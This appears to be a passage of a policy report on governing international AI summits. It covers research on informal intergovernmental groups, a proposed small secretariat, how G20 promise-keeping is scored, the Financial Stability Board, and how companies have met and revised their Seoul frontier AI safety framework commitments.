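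Vabulas and Snidal attribute the appeal of informal groups mainly to control. Without a secretariat, there are no international officials who could develop aims of their own. Governments can talk in confidence, avoid binding themselves and change direction without renegotiating a treaty. This matters most in security, the main subject of 32% of the informal groups but only 4% of formal organisations. Frontier AI has obvious security uses, so some governments will probably want to keep the summits informal for the same reason. An earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011), adds that a government may also support an informal group to prevent a formal one whose decisions it would dislike.

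Most of the informal groups last. Of the 149 in the 2020 data, 19 (13%) had ended without a replacement. Another 32 had gained a secretariat, 11 of them together with a treaty. By contrast, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ended.

### What the survival figures can show

Those last two figures may overstate how well forums do without an office. Vabulas and Snidal point out that informal groups are younger on average, so they have had less time to fail. They also acknowledge that their data may favour groups that left records. A group that met twice in the 1970s and then stopped is probably missing, and leaving out such groups makes the failure rate look lower.

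The studies by Gray and by Debre and Dijkstra both covered organisations that had a secretariat, so neither shows how much better or worse a forum does with one than without one. Nearly half of Gray's cases were zombies or dead despite having had offices. She also notes that where countries only need to coordinate on a simple matter, an organisation can thrive with no staff.

Cause and effect are hard to separate too. Governments give staff and money to the organisations they value, and they would probably keep those going anyway. They might also choose an unattractive city for a body they expect to fail. Gray doubts this, because governments would be unlikely to found an organisation they expected to fail. Her main results also held when she accounted for how similarly the members voted at the UN. Debre and Dijkstra say they are establishing a relationship and leave the exact cause to further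 research.

These staff numbers may exaggerate the link between an organisation's size and its survival. The researchers had exact figures for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They counted an organisation as small if written sources gave no sign of a large office. Organisations that died long ago are less likely to have left such signs, so some that failed may have been counted as small when they had large offices.

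Survival is also a poor measure of usefulness, because it counts zombies as successes. Trade figures can understate an organization's usefulness. The Economic Community of West African States never achieved much on trade, but by Gray's account many people consider its peacekeeping arrangements the most effective in Africa.

The evidence shows that a forum can survive without a secretariat and can be unproductive with one. A better test of a secretariat's effect would compare what members did before and after in the 32 informal groups that gained one. Even then, the governments that added a secretariat may already have been more committed than the others.

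The research is most relevant to the AI summits on the question of size. The informal groups have 24 members on average, and 81% have no more than 40. Vabulas and Snidal think that such groups are less effective at coordinating large numbers of members because they have no staff. About 90 governments and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Few informal groups are that large, so their experience is only a limited guide to whether the summits can manage without an office.

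### Objections to a standing office

Whoever hosts a secretariat can influence it through hiring, visas and daily contact. Companies can gain influence too. Brookings complains that almost half the speakers at a recent AI summit run by the ITU came from technology firms. Governments can reduce these risks by hiring staff from many countries, limiting any one member's share of the budget and appointing the director jointly. Members can also direct a secretariat housed in another organisation, as FATF's members do.

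The staff may have their own interests too. Debre and Dijkstra cite research on the World Health Organization, whose officials, when under pressure, played governments off against each other. A team of ten would have fewer opportunities to do this, but it would still write the minutes and the first draft of any progress report. Governments should therefore be able to correct the record, but the original entry should stay visible.

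China is not a member of the OECD, which makes Paris a difficult location for a secretariat. Velasco and colleagues warn that China's absence could damage trust in an office there. FATF partly answers this concern, since China joined in 2007 and a Chinese official was its president from 2019 to 2020. But China joined 18 years after FATF began, when FATF's standards already affected how other countries treated Chinese banks. China has not joined GPAI, whose members commit to the OECD's principles on AI. It has also announced its own World AI Cooperation Organization, although its delegation in New Delhi did not mention the plan in its remarks, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS. Chinese officials can clearly work with an office in Paris, but they have less reason to do so on AI than they had with FATF.

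Cost is a serious objection to an office on the scale of Bonn's but a minor one to a core team of ten, which would cost less in a year than the main event in Geneva alone. Securing regular funding is harder. A finance ministry that will happily pay for a summit that gives its own leader publicity may be less willing to pay for administrative work the year after.

Hosts might also care less about a summit they cannot shape. A core team avoids most of this problem if it leaves the theme and guest list to the host and takes over work that brings the host little credit. New hosts would still lose the ability to quietly drop awkward old promises once there is a public list of them. That will be the main reason some governments support a standing office and others oppose it.

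The last objection is that offices outlive their purpose, as Gray's zombies did. Her later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), complicates this with the case of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. As the money ran out in the 1950s, the members kept meeting but achieved less, and talks on a European free trade area failed. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD. A strict rule against idle offices might have closed it a few years before that.

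Gray also distinguishes two reasons an institution may produce little. Its staff may lack the capacity to do what governments want, or governments may not want to do anything. More resources help only with the first. The AI summits have had both problems. A few more staff could have gotten the Paris governance group's review published, but no secretariat would have persuaded the United States and Britain to sign.

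### A core team for the AI summits

Velasco and colleagues do not specify the size, budget or location of their core team, so any detailed description of it is an inference from how other bodies work.

| Feature | A possible design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 to 12 permanent staff, plus officials on loan from the previous, current and next hosts | Inferred from the Wassenaar Arrangement's 13 staff for 42 states |
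| Home | A small independent body in Geneva | Inferred from the need for a place that both the United States and China would accept |
| Funding | About 3 million francs a year, scaled to the size of each economy, with nothing from AI companies | Rough estimate; the scale follows FATF |
| Powers | Keep the archive, ask for progress reports, publish the replies and brief hosts | Inferred from ordinary secretariat work |
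| Review date | 2030, with closure unless governments renew the mandate | Inferred from FATF's fixed terms |

The budget assumes about 200,000 francs for each permanent staff member, including office costs, or 2.4 million for twelve. The rest would help delegates from poorer countries attend meetings. Split equally among the sixteen members of the memo's provisional core group, the whole budget would come to less than 200,000 francs each. The officials on loan would stay on their own governments' payrolls.

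Basing the secretariat in Geneva is a compromise. The OECD could start faster and knows the subject better, but China is not a member. ITU is already in Geneva and China belongs to it, but it runs its own AI summit. A separate body would need a legal form before it could employ staff or rent an office. Swiss law offers one, which the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial regulators based in Basel, already uses. The Swiss government would gain some influence as the permanent host, so it should probably not also choose the director.

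The team's most important power would be to send each government a short form once a year for every promise it had made. The team would publish the answers and name the governments that sent none, but it would not grade anyone. Governments that dislike assessment might accept this more readily than scores, though some would still object. The team should also have the right to propose unfinished subjects to the next host, who could decline them but would have to do so publicly.

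A team this small would have far fewer than the 50 staff associated with long survival in Debre and Dijkstra's data. It could not be expected to save the summits if leaders stopped coming. Its job would be to make each handover less wasteful while the summits continue.

If the team started in mid-2027, it could hire some of the people who had just run the Geneva summit, before they moved to other jobs. It would have about three years of work to show at the review. Gray's brief suggests comparing an institution's meetings and output with its own earlier record. For the AI summits, governments could check how many promises had an up-to-date entry and whether new hosts had used the files. They should decide whether to renew the funding at least a year before it runs out, because good staff will start looking for other work well before then.

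## How far G20 promises are kept, and how this is measured

A core team of this kind would publish governments' answers without grading them. The G20 has no such team, but Kirton's G20 Research Group in Toronto has graded G20 promises from the outside since the leaders first met in 2008. The group uses public information and doesn't need anyone's permission. Its scores are probably the best guide to how well governments keep voluntary promises in a large forum without a secretariat, although the headline percentages are easy to misread.

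### From a declaration to a score

The researchers start by listing every commitment in the leaders' declaration. A passage counts as a commitment if it is a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent". In *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, Wu and Kaur (2025) counted 174 commitments from the November 2024 summit in Brazil.

They then assessed the 13 of the 174 that the group calls priority commitments. The selection has to reflect the host's priorities and the range of the agenda, and allow comparison with other summits. Each commitment has to be measurable, and governments must be able to make some progress on it within a year.

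For each commitment, a team writes scoring rules, searches official documents and news reports for evidence, and scores every member's compliance. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite of what it promised. The team averages the scores and converts the result into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so an average of 0 becomes 50%.

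One Rio commitment was to support the African Union's plans for trade and economic integration under Agenda 2063, its fifty-year development strategy. The analysts narrowed this to two aims: infrastructure that connects the continent, and easier movement of people, goods and services across its borders. A member scored +1 for strong action on both aims, 0 for strong action on one or moderate action on both, and −1 for taking no action or working against the aims, for example by putting up trade barriers.

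Nine members complied in full, eight in part and four not at all:

(9 × 1 + 8 × 0 + 4 × −1) / 21 = 5 / 21 ≈ +0.24

(0.24 + 1) / 2 = 0.62, or 62%

Only nine of the 21 members, or 43%, complied in full, including the African Union, which scored +1 for supporting its own integration. The 62% score is higher because it adds half the share of members that complied partly. Thirteen members complying fully and eight doing nothing would produce the same score.

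### The Rio results

The table shows nine of the 13 commitments, with counts based on Wu and Kaur's scores for each member.

| Commitment | Full | Partial | None | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains for the energy transition | 18 | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| Disaster risk reduction | 16 | 4 | 1 | 86% |
| Sound fiscal policy | 15 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Cuts in greenhouse gases | 9 | 10 | 2 | 67% |
| World Bank finance for poorer countries | 5 | 15 | 0 | 63% |
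| African Union integration | 9 | 8 | 4 | 62% |
| Fertiliser shortages | 5 | 13 | 3 | 55% |
| Reform of global institutions | 4 | 14 | 3 | 52% |
| Humanitarian aid in Gaza and Lebanon | 2 | 16 | 3 | 48% |

The commitments on World Bank finance and African integration scored almost the same percentage, but nearly twice as many members complied fully with the one on Africa. The commitment on Gaza and Lebanon scored 48%, although only Indonesia and the European Union complied with it in full.

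Across all 13 commitments, members averaged 64% in the interim report, which covered the period to the end of May 2025, and 70% in the final report that November. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026) write in *G7 France* that scores in the sister project on the G7 usually rise between the interim and final reports too. Of the 272 individual scores behind the 70% average, 135 were +1, 112 were 0 and 25 were −1, so members complied in full about half the time.

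The average for the previous summit, in New Delhi in 2023, was 85%. The United States' score fell from 94% to 27%, the lowest of any member, after a new president took office two months into the assessment period. Without the United States, the Rio average would still have been only 72%, so most of the fall must have come from other members or from the choice of commitments. The researchers assessed nine commitments for New Delhi and a different 13 for Rio.

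The Rio result is close to the long-run average of 71%, which Kirton (2026) reports in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* from 447 assessments of commitments made between 2008 and 2024. Leaders made 3,656 commitments in those years, so the group has left about seven in eight unscored.

### What the scores can miss

Members may have kept the unscored commitments better or worse than the scored ones. The 13 scored from Rio were prominent and measurable, and governments could act on them within a year. A random sample would have included vaguer promises and ones that take longer to carry out. The Rio score of 70% covers only those 13 commitments, so it doesn't measure whether members kept the other 161.

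The 2017 Hamburg summit suggests how much the choice of commitments to assess can affect the result. Wu and Kaur list the summit's average compliance as 87%, while Kirton's assessment of the Johannesburg summit gives 65% for Hamburg, based on 43 commitments. The 87% appears to cover only 17 commitments, because the members' scores behind it are all multiples of one seventeenth. If those 17 are among the 43, the other 26 averaged about 50%.

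Analysts also have to judge how much an action is worth. Argentina scored 0 on African integration. In its favour, Wu and Kaur record that an ambassador visited a company's factory in South Africa, Moroccan markets opened to Argentine exports, and an official took part in a meeting between Africa and Latin America. Australia also scored 0, although it had run a course on making trade easier within Africa and lent $100 million to an infrastructure fund for Africa and Asia. A scale with only three values cannot show the difference between the two countries' actions. A stricter analyst might have given Argentina −1, because selling more Argentine goods to Morocco does little to connect African countries with each other. That change would have lowered the average from 62% to 60%.

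Written scoring rules keep such judgements fairly consistent, which matters in a project of this size. The Rio report runs to 1,554 pages and lists more than 120 analysts. At least some of the team are students. Ilya Goheen, one of its editors, was still an undergraduate when he co-chaired the G7 project's summit studies in 2026. The group invites comments and can change a score when new evidence appears. This corrects mistakes but probably also helps governments that publicise their work well or reply. Some errors remain in the final report. Wu and Kaur, for example, give the end of the assessment period as both 20 August and 5 November 2025.

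It is harder still to tell whether a summit caused what governments did, because a high score shows only that they acted in line with their promises. The United States scored −1 on eight of the Rio commitments, but +1 on fertiliser and +1 on supply chains for the energy transition, which include critical minerals. The new administration is unlikely to have acted on either subject to keep a promise its predecessor made in Rio. Most governments also had their own reasons to secure minerals and manage their budgets. To isolate the summit's effect, researchers would need to compare members with similar countries outside the G20, or with what the same governments were doing before the summit.

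### What goes with higher compliance

Compliance varies widely by subject. Kirton puts it at 81% for macroeconomic policy, 76% for financial regulation and 60% for crime and corruption. He also collects his colleagues' findings on which factors accompany higher compliance in each subject.

On climate change, compliance was higher when ministers had met on the subject and when commitments had short deadlines or referred to the responsible UN body. Compliance on jobs, infrastructure and the environment was also higher when ministers had met. On reform of the international financial institutions, it was higher when commitments had deadlines, and on gender equality, when members had agreed to monitor themselves. Kirton also matched six subjects with an international organisation that works on them, such as taxation with the OECD. Average compliance on these six was 74%, only three points above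 the average for all subjects.

These are correlations, and governments choose which promises get deadlines and which subjects get meetings. A sherpa will accept a date more readily if the ministry at home is already on course to meet it. Ministers tend to meet on subjects their governments care about, and those governments would probably do more on them anyway. The samples are also small, with nine assessments for infrastructure and eleven for financial institutions. With so few assessments and many possible causes to test, some links will appear by chance.

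Promises that require little of members are easier to keep, which could also raise the scores. Most members wanted secure supply chains for their own industries, and that commitment scored 93%. Providing more money for poorer countries through the World Bank would have cost more, and that commitment scored 63%. But expense doesn't explain every score, since the commitment to work for better global institutions required no spending and scored only 52%. A forum could raise its average by promising less, so a rising score shows improvement only if the promises have not become easier.

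Governments give follow-up little credit for helping them keep their promises. In the survey for the G20@20 Review, the South African G20 Presidency asked members what had helped them carry out commitments. On a five-point scale, 70% gave the highest rating to political will and leadership, and none gave it to follow-up mechanisms or to peer pressure and public scrutiny. These answers may understate the effect of outside pressure, because few governments would say that it had changed their policy. In another part of the survey, 75% agreed that international organisations had monitored commitments effectively.

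Members were especially positive about the Brisbane target, which has a number, a deadline and outside monitoring. In 2014 the leaders promised to reduce the gap between men's and women's participation in the workforce by 25% by 2025. About 80% of members named the target among the most effective results of the G20's first cycle of presidencies, and several said that such targets had directly influenced their national policies. Annual progress reports by the OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, kept the subject on the agenda for a decade but did not get every government to act. When leaders in Rio promised to carry out a plan for reaching and extending the target, members scored only 60%, and five of them scored −1.

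### Too many subjects and too little follow-up

Twenty of the G20's 21 members answered a survey for the G20@20 Review, which the South African G20 Presidency published in December 2025. Three-quarters of them said the G20 had become less effective. They mainly blamed geopolitical tension, an overly broad agenda, and weak continuity from year to year.

Only 20% rated the G20 effective at carrying out commitments, and only 15% at monitoring them. This is a much harsher judgment than a compliance score of around 70%. Both can be right, because a member may take some action on most promises without the group as a whole achieving much.

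The agenda grew because each presidency could add subjects and later ones rarely removed them. One member called this "inflationary inertia". By 2025 the G20 had 21 working groups, including those on finance, plus temporary task forces. About 80% of members thought the sherpa track had the wrong number of groups, compared with only 15% for the finance track. About 40% rated the work on culture and tourism ineffective.

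Continuity has suffered too. Fewer than half of members thought the troika and the rotating presidency had followed up past commitments effectively. Around 70% said they had no easy access to a full set of past documents. Many use the Toronto researchers' database, so the closest thing the G20 has to an archive is kept by an outside university group.

The Review describes several ways to ease the crowded agenda, such as having each presidency choose fewer priorities and pause groups it doesn't need. An advisory panel, including several former sherpas, discussed closing groups after three years unless members found a reason to continue. Some members wanted to limit declarations to five pages or 5,000 words. The Johannesburg declaration, issued eight days after the Review's date, was more than twice that long.

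Other remedies deal with follow-up. Working groups could regularly check progress on their main commitments, as the development group already does. They could also have co-chairs who serve for several years, which finance track members say has improved continuity. Some members suggested that the three troika countries agree on joint aims. The Review also recommends repeating the exercise every three to five years.

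Governments disagree about how far to take this. Some warned against stronger monitoring because they think the G20 can reach consensus only when its promises are non-binding. Four in five were content with the current level of informality, and the advisory panel advised against permanent staff. Several remedies would also limit each host's freedom, which many members want to protect. The American presidency of 2026 has cut the number of groups far more sharply than the Review proposed.

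Kirton doubts that fewer promises would mean better compliance. Macroeconomic policy has had the most promises, 530, and also the highest compliance. He finds a similar pattern within energy, health and several other subjects, although on development fewer promises go with higher compliance. The number of promises may reflect how much governments care about a subject. If so, adding promises about tourism would not make governments care more about it, and dropping them would do little harm. Kirton also objects that the Review's list of core subjects leaves out terrorism and migration, which have above-average compliance, though his figures for those two rest on only six and three assessments.

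### The pledge on fossil fuel subsidies

Two promises from the G20's early years show the difference it makes to assign a promise to an organisation. At the Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, leaders promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term. Such subsidies use public money to make fuel cheaper to buy or produce, which encourages people to burn more of it. The South African G20 Presidency describes the pledge as the G20's first major joint commitment on energy and climate.

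The pledge gave no deadline more specific than "medium term", and members never agreed on a common definition of "inefficient". Each government could therefore decide which of its subsidies the pledge covered, and could exclude all of them by judging them efficient.

Follow-up has been voluntary too. Several members have had their subsidies peer reviewed by officials from other countries, with technical help from the OECD. China and the United States went first, in 2016, seven years after the Pittsburgh summit. A government can learn from a review which subsidies it has and what other countries did about similar ones. But governments can decline to take part, and those that volunteer are probably already more willing to reform.

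Subsidies remain large. The International Monetary Fund estimated that measures keeping fuel prices below the cost of supply were worth about $1.3 trillion worldwide in 2022, thirteen years after the pledge. That year was unusual because energy prices had jumped and many governments tried to protect households. Progress is hard to measure because holding down a price costs less when the market price falls, so the total can shrink even if governments haven't changed their policies.

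### Bank rules and the Financial Stability Board

For bank regulation, by contrast, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, in response to the financial crisis. The FSB has its own staff and brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the international bodies that write financial standards. In the G20@20 survey, 85% of members named its creation as one of the G20's most effective initiatives on finance.

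The FSB and the standard-setting bodies turn leaders' broad promises into detailed recommendations, then check what each member has done about them. They divided this work in a framework that G20 leaders endorsed in 2011, which gives the most important reforms the closest monitoring. The checks include regular progress reports, peer reviews of individual countries, and peer reviews of a single subject across many countries. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, members have to undergo peer reviews as a condition of membership. By contrast, members could decline peer reviews of their fossil fuel subsidies.

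Even so, the reforms are incomplete. In 2025 South Africa's presidency asked the FSB to review its own monitoring because of concern that governments were losing interest in the reforms. The table summarises the first results from the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025).

| Reform | Purpose | State in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III | Make banks hold more capital and cash against losses | Incomplete after nearly two decades |
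| Rules for failing banks | Let large banks fail without a public rescue | Significant progress, with gaps in funding and legal powers |
| Derivatives | Make trading in complex contracts safer and more visible | Largely complete, but regulators make less use of the data |
| Investment funds | Limit the damage when many investors withdraw at once | Uneven between countries |
| Pay | Stop rewarding excessive risk | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |

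The review's chair, Randal Quarles, reported much progress but also a worrying pattern of delayed or stalled reforms in recent years. Although the FSB called him an external chair, he had led it from December 2018 to December 2021, and the four officials who assisted him came from its members. Given these ties, they had little reason to exaggerate the gaps, which makes the criticism more credible.

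The results also show a limit of the Toronto scores. Kirton's 76% for financial regulation measures whether governments acted on selected commitments between one summit and the next, while the FSB checks whether the rules are in place. A government could score +1 every year for taking a useful step and still not have the rules in place. Kirton's most recent assessment in this field also covers the 2018 summit, so the score would not reflect any later slowdown.

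More monitoring may not close the gaps, because the FSB's decisions are not binding and each country decides when and how to apply them. The FSB's staff can identify a missing rule, but a national parliament or regulator has to adopt it. Quarles's first report did not examine the reasons for delay, so it doesn't show whether governments lacked information, faced opposition from banks or had changed their minds. It also can't show how much less they would have done without the FSB.

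The comparison with fuel subsidies has a similar weakness, because the two promises differ in more than their follow-up. A weak bank in one country can damage banks elsewhere, so governments have a strong reason to watch each other's rules. Cutting a fuel subsidy raises prices for a government's own voters, and other governments gain little from insisting on it. The FSB also began work while the memory of the crisis was fresh. These advantages probably explain some of its better record.

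The experience of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) with crypto-assets may be more relevant to AI, because the crypto market also changes quickly and crosses borders easily. In October 2025 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers that members were applying its crypto framework unevenly. This lets firms choose the countries with the weakest rules. The FSB could at least identify the problem, because its members had already agreed on what the rules should contain.

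The second part of the review was to examine the monitoring methods and recommend improvements (FSB, 2025). The Bank of Japan (2026) announced the publication of the 2026 report in October. A month later the FSB returned to the same difficulty in another field, the G20's plan to improve payments between countries. It said in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border payments* (2026) that meaningful progress would depend on national authorities carrying out the plan, on cooperation with private firms and on continued support from international organisations.

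## What happened to the promises made at AI summits

The FSB checks its members against rules they have already agreed, whereas AI companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to write rules for themselves and publish them before the next summit, in Paris. Outsiders can check this promise, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, more easily than most of what the AI summits have produced, because it specified what the companies would publish and by when.

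### What the companies signed

Sixteen organisations signed the commitments in Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE. The text has eight numbered commitments, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit to show how they were meeting the commitments.

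A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Under the Seoul text, a company assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It also describes its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If safeguards can't keep the risk below the thresholds, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

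Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The signatories gave no one the job of checking whether they kept the commitments. They promised to tell the public how they were carrying them out, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped to judge whether they followed their own frameworks, so a company could keep that promise by reporting that no outsiders were involved. Home governments could advise on thresholds and see confidential details "as appropriate".

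Governments made a related promise the next day. They set a goal of working with companies, academics and civil society to develop proposals on severe AI risks, for discussion before the Paris summit (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

### Counting the frameworks

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has kept the most useful record of companies' AI safety frameworks. It introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, so it has an interest in their success. In August 2024 it compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR (2025) listed twelve, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, although xAI's was still a draft. In December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)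 listed the same twelve companies.

Naver and Magic had published their frameworks in mid-2024. The other seven appeared around the Paris deadline, and no other company published its first framework between March and December 2025. This is fairly good evidence that the deadline mattered. Some of the seven companies might have published anyway, since several competitors already had, but then the frameworks would probably have appeared more evenly over time.

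Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then: Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Six of the twenty had published nothing that METR counted as a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

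The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic. The ten included Meta and xAI, which METR credited with frameworks. Trackers can therefore report very different results without making mistakes, because they apply different tests.

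| Result | Companies counted | What they had to publish | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 16 | Original signatories | Every component of the promise | February 2025 |
| 10 of 16 | Original signatories | A framework for severe risks | December 2025 |
| 12 of 20 | All signatories | A framework for severe risks | December 2025 |
| 14 of 20 | All signatories | Any related document, including IBM's and Samsung's | December 2025 |

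The percentage depends much more on the definition of a framework than on the number of signatories, which changes it only from 63% (10 of 16) to 60% (12 of 20).

### What the frameworks contain

A study first released in December 2025 examined the substance of all twelve frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and managing the whole process inside the company. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 100% if it met the highest possible standard, and less for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will".

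The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The table lists them alongside three elements that METR looked for in the same frameworks, all close to what the companies had promised in Seoul.

| Company | Score | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
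| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only half of the frameworks contain all three elements. A company whose framework lacks a capability threshold has not necessarily broken its promise, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk. But publishing a framework on time is much easier than making substantial promises in it. Cohere, for example, had published a framework and still scored 8%.

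Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on finding dangers they had not already thought of, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored 0% on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Few companies stated the level of risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check, and most used words like "severe" without defining them.

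The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices than airlines or nuclear plants. These factors don't explain all of the low scores, because a company that copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The scores also describe what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, so a careless company with a thorough document could score higher than a cautious one with a thin document. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also involve judgement, and the organisation behind the study had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

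### Promises that shrank

Some companies later revised their frameworks to promise less. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards, but in the final version that August, it said only that it "may" do so. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

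The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework no longer named the internal councils that review safety decisions, and referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to weigh the added risk from a model against what competitors had already released.

The most discussed change came on 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit closed, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic had published the original policy, the first framework of this kind, in September 2023.

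Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic argued less careful developers would take the lead if it stopped alone. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections and turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Those reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances.

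Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but later saw it more favourably. A footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

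By July there was some reason for that worry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind's clause about competitors was older than version 3.0, so Anthropic did not start all of this. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. A panel of seven experts assigns the index's grades, and Anthropic's C+ was the highest of the nine companies. Two of the 37 indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the overall grades partly measure agreement with the institute's concerns.

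It is debatable whether dropping a pause breaks the Seoul promise. The companies agreed not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but they reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. Anthropic explained its change at length. The December study found no clear justification for many of the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. The summits have no procedure for deciding whether a revision went too far.

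Companies also revise their frameworks much more often than summits meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. An official who read the policy during the New Delhi summit would need to read it again before the Geneva summit. However, METR's *Published company policies* lists all nine versions since 2023, so outsiders can compare them.

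### From a summit promise to a legal duty

Some governments have since made such frameworks compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Fines run up to $1 million for each violation. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU's more detailed code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

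This may be the most lasting effect of the Seoul commitments, although the summit was only partly responsible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks that lawmakers could have copied anyway. Seoul and the Paris deadline made such frameworks look normal across the industry, which probably made them easier to write into law.

A company that is legally required to follow its own framework, and can be fined for breaking it, has a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document to meet its legal obligations, and the study released that month described it as less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy.

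The laws also leave gaps. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still urged Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework, more than two years after both had signed in Seoul. Mistral ranked last of the nine companies, despite being based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules. The institute linked the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. If that is right, the laws are now helping to prompt companies to publish frameworks, as the Paris summit did in early 2025.

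### The New Delhi company commitments

Companies made promises on other subjects at the New Delhi summit. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

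In the first commitment, Fortune reported, companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated information about the use of their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* has a looser version, in which companies will "work to generate evidence" that supports policymaking. A company could do that without publishing very much.

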